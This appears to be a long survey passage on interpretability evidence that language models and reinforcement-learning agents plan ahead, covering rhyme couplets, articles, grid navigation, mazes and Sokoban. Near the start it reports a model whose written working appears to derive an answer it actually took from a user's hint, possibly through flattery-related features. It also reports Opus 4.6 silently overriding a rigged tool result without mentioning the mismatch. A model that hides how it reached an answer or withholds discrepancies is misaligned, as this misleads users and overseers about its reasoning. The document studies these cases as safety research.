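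Lindsey and colleagues treat the hint case as a second example of a model working backwards from a goal. It is good evidence for the third part of the test because the end point determines an intermediate step in an argument, whereas in the rhyme it determined only a turn of phrase. It is weaker evidence for the first part because the number 4 was already in the prompt, so the features for "4" could simply represent what the user had said. In the couplet, the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself because the word wasn't in the prompt.

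The case matters for safety because the written working seems to derive the answer, when the answer came first. A reader would have no obvious reason to suspect this without checking the cosine or trying several hints.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The graphs cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the result does not mean that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans half of its rhymes.

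A larger gap is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so Ameisen and colleagues can trace what information moves between positions but not why the model moves it. In the couplet, the graph shows that the "rabbit" features at the newline influence the last word, but not why the network draws on the newline at that moment. In the cosine problem, the graph doesn't explain why the model uses the hint at all. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to flattering the user might be involved, but their graphs do not show this. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add the explanation to the graphs.

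The examples are also few, and the researchers chose them because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly" a biased sample. Even in these successful cases, they think they have captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So the couplet experiments are strong evidence that a language model can plan a line of verse, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs for models with public weights, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Maar and colleagues report planning circuits in open models that are similar to those in Haiku.

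### Planned words in later Claude models

Anthropic researchers have since looked for planned words in larger Claude models with two other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, so a useful description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

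Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet. The description of the model's activation at the newline repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the model had read only the first line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the scaled-up difference between the two to the model's activation at the newline. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

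The Opus 4.6 steering result is weaker evidence than the Haiku experiments. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when applied at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may sit mainly in a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may be too inaccurate. They also acknowledge that an edit containing the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. The example line also keeps its comparison, so it doesn't show that the new target reorganised the words before it.

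The descriptions often include false details. For example, the one for the carrot couplet quotes a phrase about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends reading the descriptions for their general themes and confirming important findings by other means.

The second method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It is called the Jacobian lens, and it measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. They then read an activation *h* as a list of words with the formula

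lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

where norm is the network's usual rescaling step and *W* is the matrix that turns its final activations into token scores. The words at the top of the list are those that such an activation tends, on average, to make the model say.

After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped the parts of the activations that represent "fight" and "light" and left everything else unchanged, the line ended with "morning light" instead.

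The new last word is expected, because the lens defines the direction for "light" by how it makes the model more likely to output "light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative. "Morning" goes naturally with "light", and the model wrote it before reaching the rhyme, so the planned word influenced an earlier one. The exchange also preserved the rhyme, unlike the strongest injections in Haiku. But this is a single example with the two words next to each other, and the researchers made the exchange at every token position, so it doesn't locate a planning site.

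Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found representations of later text outside poetry. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers traced this to faulty training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. The representation appeared further ahead of the text than in a couplet, but it is harder to interpret, because much of the descriptions' content was a guess that the user's first language was Russian. That is a belief about the user and not necessarily a plan for the text. The transcripts also show only that the representation came before the switch, not that it caused it.

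In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph showed that it had worked out its own answer while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result when it wrote its reply. So a representation of a later word helped cause that word, as in the second part of the test, but there is no sign that it shaped the steps in between. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the mismatch at that point and had not been planning to deceive anyone.

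## Do other language models use a planned word, or only contain information about it?

Some other models use a planned word, but in the clearest cases the word is only one or two tokens away. Many models with public weights contain information about the coming rhyme at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its candidate words. But in nearly all of them, changing the activations at the line break doesn't change the rhyme. The data from different research groups mostly agree, though one group calls planning universal and others find little of it.

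### Information that a model hardly uses

Besides the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, Hanna and Ameisen give a more realistic example of future text that can be decoded but is probably not planned. They repeated a probing experiment that other researchers had presented as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They then trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would name. For Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

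To find out whether the models used this information, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal had depended on the original activations, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. Every model did so in less than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The wording before the animal also showed no sign of having been chosen to fit it. For example, one continuation had "a small, curious fox" run into a garage, but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

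The probe probably succeeded because the story itself makes some animals more likely. If stories about ponds tend to lead to ducks, a probe can learn that, and the model can work out that a duck is likely when it reaches the animal, without having chosen one in advance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies future events in stories, likewise warns that decodable information about the future may reflect anticipation, or may just help the model with the current word.

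### Changing the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui made the same comparison between reading activations and changing them, using rhymes. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested the probes on another 200.

As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text. Their accuracy fell as the target token got further away, and at eight tokens they were no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break of a couplet did far better, although the rhyme was about as far away. They were also more accurate than probes at the first token of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest model had a clear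 advantage.

Ma and Rui then patched activations between prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line. The table gives the results of patching every layer at once in four of the models.

| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word of line one | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
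|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Apart from Gemma-3 27B, no model exceeded 7% at the line break. So Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B apparently don't use the information about the rhyme that can be decoded there. One explanation Ma and Rui consider is that the line break token attends to the word before it, and so picks up information about the rhyme whether or not anything later uses it.

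In Gemma-3 27B, unlike the other models, the position where patching changes the rhyme shifts between layers. When one layer is patched at a time, patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 this reverses, and the effect at the line break peaks at 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui conclude that the information moves from the last word to the line break, and that the model then reads it from there. They traced this move to five attention heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that each move information in their own way. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the peak effect. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

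The exact percentages are uncertain because these patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. Steering on a larger set of prompts produced the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Gemma-3 27B also has a backup route. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word alone, but it failed when they blocked both.

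Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a larger version of the patching test on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. The poems in each pair differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme, and the model wrote the fourth line. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from the other poem gave the fourth line the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The activations differed between the two poems, so they contained information about which word ended the third line, but the model made no detectable use of that information when it produced the rhyme.

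In another experiment, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break, and the same model began its next line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the required rhyme. The injection had a strong effect, but it did not last until the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, an injection at the line break put the new word at the end of the line.

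Jacopin does not claim to refute the Haiku result. Claude 3.5 Haiku is hundreds of times larger than the models in these tests, and planning at the line break may appear only above some size. Jacopin also selected features by the words they directly promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. The patching test avoids that problem because it replaces whole activations rather than selected features. But Jacopin could run it on only one model, because the other candidate did not rhyme reliably enough.

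### Does the coming rhyme shape the rest of the line?

Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their patching results concern forward planning. Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme to another, for example from words like "sing" to words like "light". For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position that worked best. In nearly all the models, the second line ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes correctly.

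The words in the middle of the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether such changes lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. Suppose the first line ended in "brick" and the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model is then given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the line's own wording must favour that rhyme. All 23 models did this. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

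The poem's subject could also explain the result for ordinary lines. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so the second may mention stars and then "light" for reasons unrelated to sound. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line and its subject stay the same while the rhyme changes. The steering vector might still carry a little meaning along with the sound, but it averages over 85 different lines for each rhyme, so most of that meaning should cancel out.

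Maar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which read from the last word of the first line and from the line break and pass the information to later positions. They ran the model without steering but gave these two heads their activations from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on which words the model favoured partway through the line.

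The strength of steering is harder to compare between models. Jacopin points out that Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, although the vectors' lengths range from about 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The same setting therefore pushes some models much harder than others. This makes any ranking of the models less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the finding that steering works.

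Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They collected 985 first lines and studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if near-rhymes such as "craze" and "page" count. For the larger models, their attribution graphs showed a simple procedure:

1. The model starts the second line with little planning.
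2. Near the end of the line, features that recognise an approaching line ending become active.
3. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line and fetch the features for its final sound.
4. The sound features then help it choose a rhyming word.

The models come close to pure improvisation, retrieving the rhyme just before they use it. Hanna and Ameisen confirmed parts of this procedure by intervention. For instance, when they strengthened the features for an approaching line ending, the models produced a rhyme more than two tokens early.

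Steering the sound features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases in the two largest models, so those models planned forward. Steering also changed the words in between more than random sampling would. But the new words did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme, because with steering still on, the model was as likely to produce that rhyme after the original wording as after the new wording.

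The apparent contradiction with Maar and colleagues may come from a difference between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could get the rhyme from it at the last moment, whatever wording came before. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only that wording to use, and their test can detect a much weaker influence. A modest preference for words that lead to the right rhyme would show up in their test, but could disappear when the first line is available.

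Hanna and Ameisen found a few exceptions. In some couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", active before the phrase "in the night". When they injected such features into ordinary prose, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording that suited it. Hanna and Ameisen think the models use these features to plan short phrases, not whole lines.

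### One or two words ahead

The evidence for backward planning is stronger when grammar requires it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, including one of an accountant, and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. Accuracy on "an" rose with model size and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

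The attribution graphs contained features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", before the article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", suppressing these features made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because a model can get "a" right by default.

The noun features influence the choice between "a" and "an" largely through other features, including ones that promote a particular article. Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature directly promotes "an" because the two words often occur together. They changed the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct route, and the effects were much weaker than when the other features could change.

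The model may also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case producing "an" would not involve planning. The same researchers therefore used arithmetic prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should continue with "is 1". A model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word, but the larger models still chose the right verb, and their features for the answer affected that choice. Small models could do the subtraction but did not use the answer early enough to get the verb right, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

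This ability did not extend to every similar task. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and few features for the noun were active. In Chinese, different nouns need different measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the features for the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task and have no single planning mechanism.

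Maar and colleagues tested articles by asking models questions and steering them, near the end of the question, from answers such as "an eye" towards answers such as "a heart". The articles shifted in the right direction in all 23 models, even those with only a billion parameters. This fits with the failures of the small Qwen-3 models, because shifting how often a model writes "an" is easier than producing the right article in most cases. Maar and colleagues also gave two worked examples in each prompt, one with "a" and one with "an", and mostly kept questions that small models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning features in models that did badly on the task.

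In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B how many keys remain if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering towards "1" at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. The verb "is" could itself have led the model to write "1", so they also supplied "is" without steering, and the model never wrote "1". This suggests that steering changed the planned answer, which then affected the verb. However, this was one of the questions where steering had the most effect, and on average it rarely changed the number.

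### Planning in poems and code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea of planning into two criteria that a partly automated procedure can check. They applied them to Gemma-2-2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that do much the same job as the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets both criteria:

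- **Future-token encoding.** The later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes when the researchers convert its direction into token scores.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and removes the later token from the text.

The later token must also be absent from the prompt. Otherwise the feature could represent something the model has already read. If the intervention made the model write nonsense, the researchers labelled the case "can't say" and set it aside, since removing a plan and breaking the model can both make a word disappear.

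When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the first line of the couplet about the man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. One group of features responded to sounds like the end of "grab it", and another to words of compulsion such as "had to" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Nainani and colleagues think that sound and meaning combined at that step to produce the word. Researchers at Anthropic had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce its rhyming word in the same way.

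The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues chose 60 short Python problems that it could solve. Their procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After `sorted(marks`, it wrote a comma to make room for an instruction that would contain this 1. When the researchers suppressed features that promoted "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program sorted the list incorrectly. This is a small case of backward planning, because the comma makes sense only if something else follows it.

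Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, before its developers trained it to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one that it failed, it had features for a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and for a minus sign that belonged in a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. So a model may represent several future tokens at once, and it may fail because a wrong one has more influence on what it writes.

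The second criterion is looser than backward planning, because the words in between only have to change, not lead up to the target. A strong intervention could easily change them for other reasons. Nainani and colleagues also found features that met both criteria even though only one of the ten tokens each feature most strongly promoted appeared later in the text, and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. Such a match could be a coincidence. The procedure can also miss plans, because it looks only for features that promote one exact token, which excludes features for a sound or a general idea.

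### How far ahead, and which paths

How far ahead a model looks seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks of numbered points. They compressed a model's activations on the prompt into a short code, did the same for its state at each later token, and calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

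In the grammar task, the prompt activations were most informative about the next token. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its starting value. In the path-finding task, when the path had two intermediate points, the activations contained more information about the second than the first. One possible reason is that the model works backwards from the end, as a person might. Another is that the list of connections leaves less doubt about the later point.

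In the same study, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether models keep information about correct answers they don't give. Each problem was a network with two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. In problems the model solved, the researchers compared its information about the correct path it didn't take with its information about the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, the model had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long.

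The researchers used mutual information only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. They did not change any activations, so the results do not show that the models used the information they retained. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) lists several ways a hidden state could contain an unused continuation. The model might have worked out where that option leads, or it might only have stored how the parts of the problem fit together, which would be enough for an outside observer to reconstruct the path.

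Sion's experiments show how easily such a test can go wrong. If there are only a few options, a probe may identify the one the model rejected from information about the one it chose. Sion therefore built pairs of problems in which the model made the same choice but a different rejected option was viable. The probe was then right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and chance could explain the difference. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the alternative, since the probe might have missed it.

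### Why the verdicts differ

The table sets out what each study tested and what its authors concluded.

| Study | Main test | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steer the rhyme or answer, then check whether the wording leads up to it | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Planning is universal, though weaker in small models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Trace and change features for coming words and sounds | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Planning for articles and verbs grows with size, with little backward planning in couplets |
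| Nainani and colleagues | Suppress features that promote a later token | Gemma-2-2B | Improvises the couplet, sometimes plans in code |
| Ma and Rui | Probe and patch the line break | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Rhyme often decodable there, but only Gemma-3 27B uses it |
| Jacopin | Steer and patch the line break | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No plan found at the line break |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Measure information about later tokens | Small models trained for the study | Looks further ahead in path-finding than in grammar |

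The sharpest disagreement is between two teams whose measurements agree. Maar and colleagues call planning a "universal mechanism", while Ma and Rui find a causally active planning site at the line break in only one model. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering there worked well in Gemma3 27B and not in any Qwen or Llama model. The only other model where it clearly worked was Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Both teams could change the rhyme at the last word of the first line in most models.

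Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui about whether that last result counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count an early representation of any property of a later word as forward planning. The sound of the next rhyme is one such property, so a representation of it at the last word of the first line can count as a plan. Ma and Rui describe the same models as relying on the word they have already processed.

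If changing the activation at the last word of the first line changes the model's rhyme, that is weak evidence of a plan. When the line ends in "fright" and a researcher replaces the activation there with one from "fear", the effect is almost the same as editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "fear", including one that improvises and uses the first line's ending only when it reaches the end of the second. The activation could be information about a past word that limits what the model writes later. By the three-part test, the changed rhyme doesn't establish that the model represents a state the text has not yet reached.

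The regeneration test of Maar and colleagues is better evidence, because a memory used only at the end of the line would not affect the middle. In the models they tested, the required sound did influence earlier words. The sound therefore works as a continuation target, though a vague one. The model may represent that the line should end in a word like "light" without having selected "light" or "night". Hanna and Ameisen require a specific token or concept, so this would not count as planning under their definition, though it would under the other.

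How the model uses the information matters more than where it is stored. In Gemma-3 27B, the five attention heads might only copy the sound of "fright" from the last word to the line break, where it would still be information about a past word. To show that the line break holds a target, researchers would have to change the information there and see the wording adapt. Maar and colleagues report that steering at the line break scores nearly as well on their planning measures as steering at the last word, in both Gemma-3 27B and Gemma-2 9B. This is the best evidence so far for a target at the line break in a model with public weights.

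Model size is only part of the explanation. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models are better at choosing articles and verbs to fit a later word. But Llama-3.1 70B makes almost no use of the line break, even though it is more than twice as large as Gemma-3 27B. Ma and Rui do not know which difference in design or training is responsible.

None of this shows that these models choose a specific rhyming word in advance, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tried to test this by steering between "night" and "light". Because the two words rhyme, a memory of the required sound can't explain a switch between them. On a couplet whose first line ended in "tight", steering at the line break changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They take this as a sign that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.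 But they built the steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so the vectors may partly represent a subject, such as darkness, that makes "night" more likely without any plan to write it.

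## What is found inside systems trained to reach a target?

Networks that learned to reach a target usually contain a readable representation of the target or of the route to it. In mazes and puzzle games, editing that representation can redirect the network. But some edits work only partly, and a chess network sometimes computes a winning move but plays a different one. In a language model that navigates a grid, researchers could decode roughly where the goal was, but they could not change the model's moves by patching any single layer.

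Systems trained to reach a target are a useful check on the three-part test because we already know, more or less, what they aim at. If the test misses an aim in these systems, a negative result on a poem or a conversation means little. In a clear positive result, researchers could read the target or the plan from the activations before the system reaches the target, and editing that representation would send the system along a workable route to the new target. Erratic behaviour after an edit would show only that the edit had damaged the network. This check measures how often the test misses real aims, but measuring how often it detects aims that don't exist requires systems known to be mere attractors.

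### A language model on a grid

The case closest to ordinary text generation comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, navigates a grid. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and includes the instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasons briefly in writing, then chooses to move up, down, left or right. It was not trained on these grids, so we know its aim from the prompt.

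Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with optimal moves computed by a standard shortest-path algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias such as going right.

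But other objects could distract it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third layout, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model picked it up 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent that ignored keys would presumably take that route about half the time. The model also reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association.

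Researchers trained probes to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason and just after it finished. Each probe received an activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what the square contained. A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70% of the time. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on grids where the neural probe reached 75.7%. Because a more powerful probe can compute more of the answer itself, the neural probe's accuracy is weaker evidence that the model already contains a map than the same accuracy from a linear probe would be. The decoded maps nearly always marked the goal's square as the goal, but often marked its neighbours too. Even on the largest grids, the best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal.

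Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from the activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after reasoning. But it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases before reasoning, and less often afterwards. Random guessing would succeed in only 0.1% of cases, but it is easy to beat because a path across a grid often continues in a straight line. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the layout and the longer route towards representing the next move. Another possibility is that the activations at the end no longer need to hold this information because the written reasoning already contains it.

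They also tested whether the model's mistakes make sense given its own map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is modest, because the real grid explained the model's moves better than the decoded map at every grid size, and moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid. Many of the errors in the decoded map therefore probably come from the probe.

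These internal findings all concern what researchers can decode. To test causation, the researchers patched activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the model and required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching the grid tokens in effect gave the model a different grid, and patching the token before the answer replaced almost everything the model had computed about its answer, so neither intervention isolates a representation of the goal.

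The information could be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, so that no single replacement is enough. Either way, a model that plainly pursues a stated goal loosely passes the first part of the three-part test, and the experiments don't settle whether it passes the other two.

### A maze network and its cheese

Researchers have had more success redirecting smaller networks that learned from reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training.

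When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close. So knowing what earned the reward isn't quite the same as knowing what the network aims for. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in over 100 maze agents trained to seek objects of particular shapes and colours. Each agent had fairly consistent preferences among objects it had never sought before. But in agents trained in two stages, a preference from the first stage often survived a second stage that rewarded a different object. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so their results don't show how the agents stored these preferences.

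Mini and colleagues examined the activations halfway through their network, which form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Eleven channels had high values where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes and recorded the network's most likely move at the fork between the two routes. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

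They then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way around the walls, so this counts as sensible redirection and is a good example of what Flint calls retargetability.

The control was only partial. Places far from the usual path to the top-right corner were hard to target. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. Subtracting the difference that the cheese makes to the activations weakened the network's pursuit of it, but adding that difference had no effect, and this asymmetry is unexplained.

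It is also debatable whether these channels represent a target. They mark the cheese's current location, which is already in the network's input, and editing them may be like adding cheese to that input where there is none. The location becomes a target only because the rest of the network steers towards it. The cosine problem given to Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the same difficulty. When a target is visible from the start, the first part of the test can't easily distinguish a representation of a future state from one of a present object.

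An edit can also change the route without changing the destination. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent learned to head for places whose internal representation resembled that of its goal. When researchers gave one patch of the map the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into that patch, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. Researchers therefore need to check both whether an edit makes a system change course and where the system ends up.

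### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban gives clearer evidence about plans than the maze does, because the board shows the targets but not the moves that lead to them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned Sokoban from reward, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The agent runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. The researchers trained linear probes on these activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

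Together, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandons one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded routes became more accurate.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a longer one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, along the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits of similar size in random directions.

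| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Random edit | Agent pushes the box along the long route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong causal evidence for a plan, because the edits changed many later moves in a coordinated way and the agent still got every box onto a target. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network whose plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. That network also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute.

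A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. Certain channels in the network each represent a direction, and a high value on a square means the agent or a box will leave that square in that direction. The network's weights extend paths one square at a time, from both the boxes and the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

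The same study found that a probe can predict a plan but work poorly for changing it. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended move in 53.2% of cases, while editing along a probe's learned direction did so in only 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Similarly, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier work had struggled to intervene on features found with linear probes, so its own experiments used sparse autoencoders.

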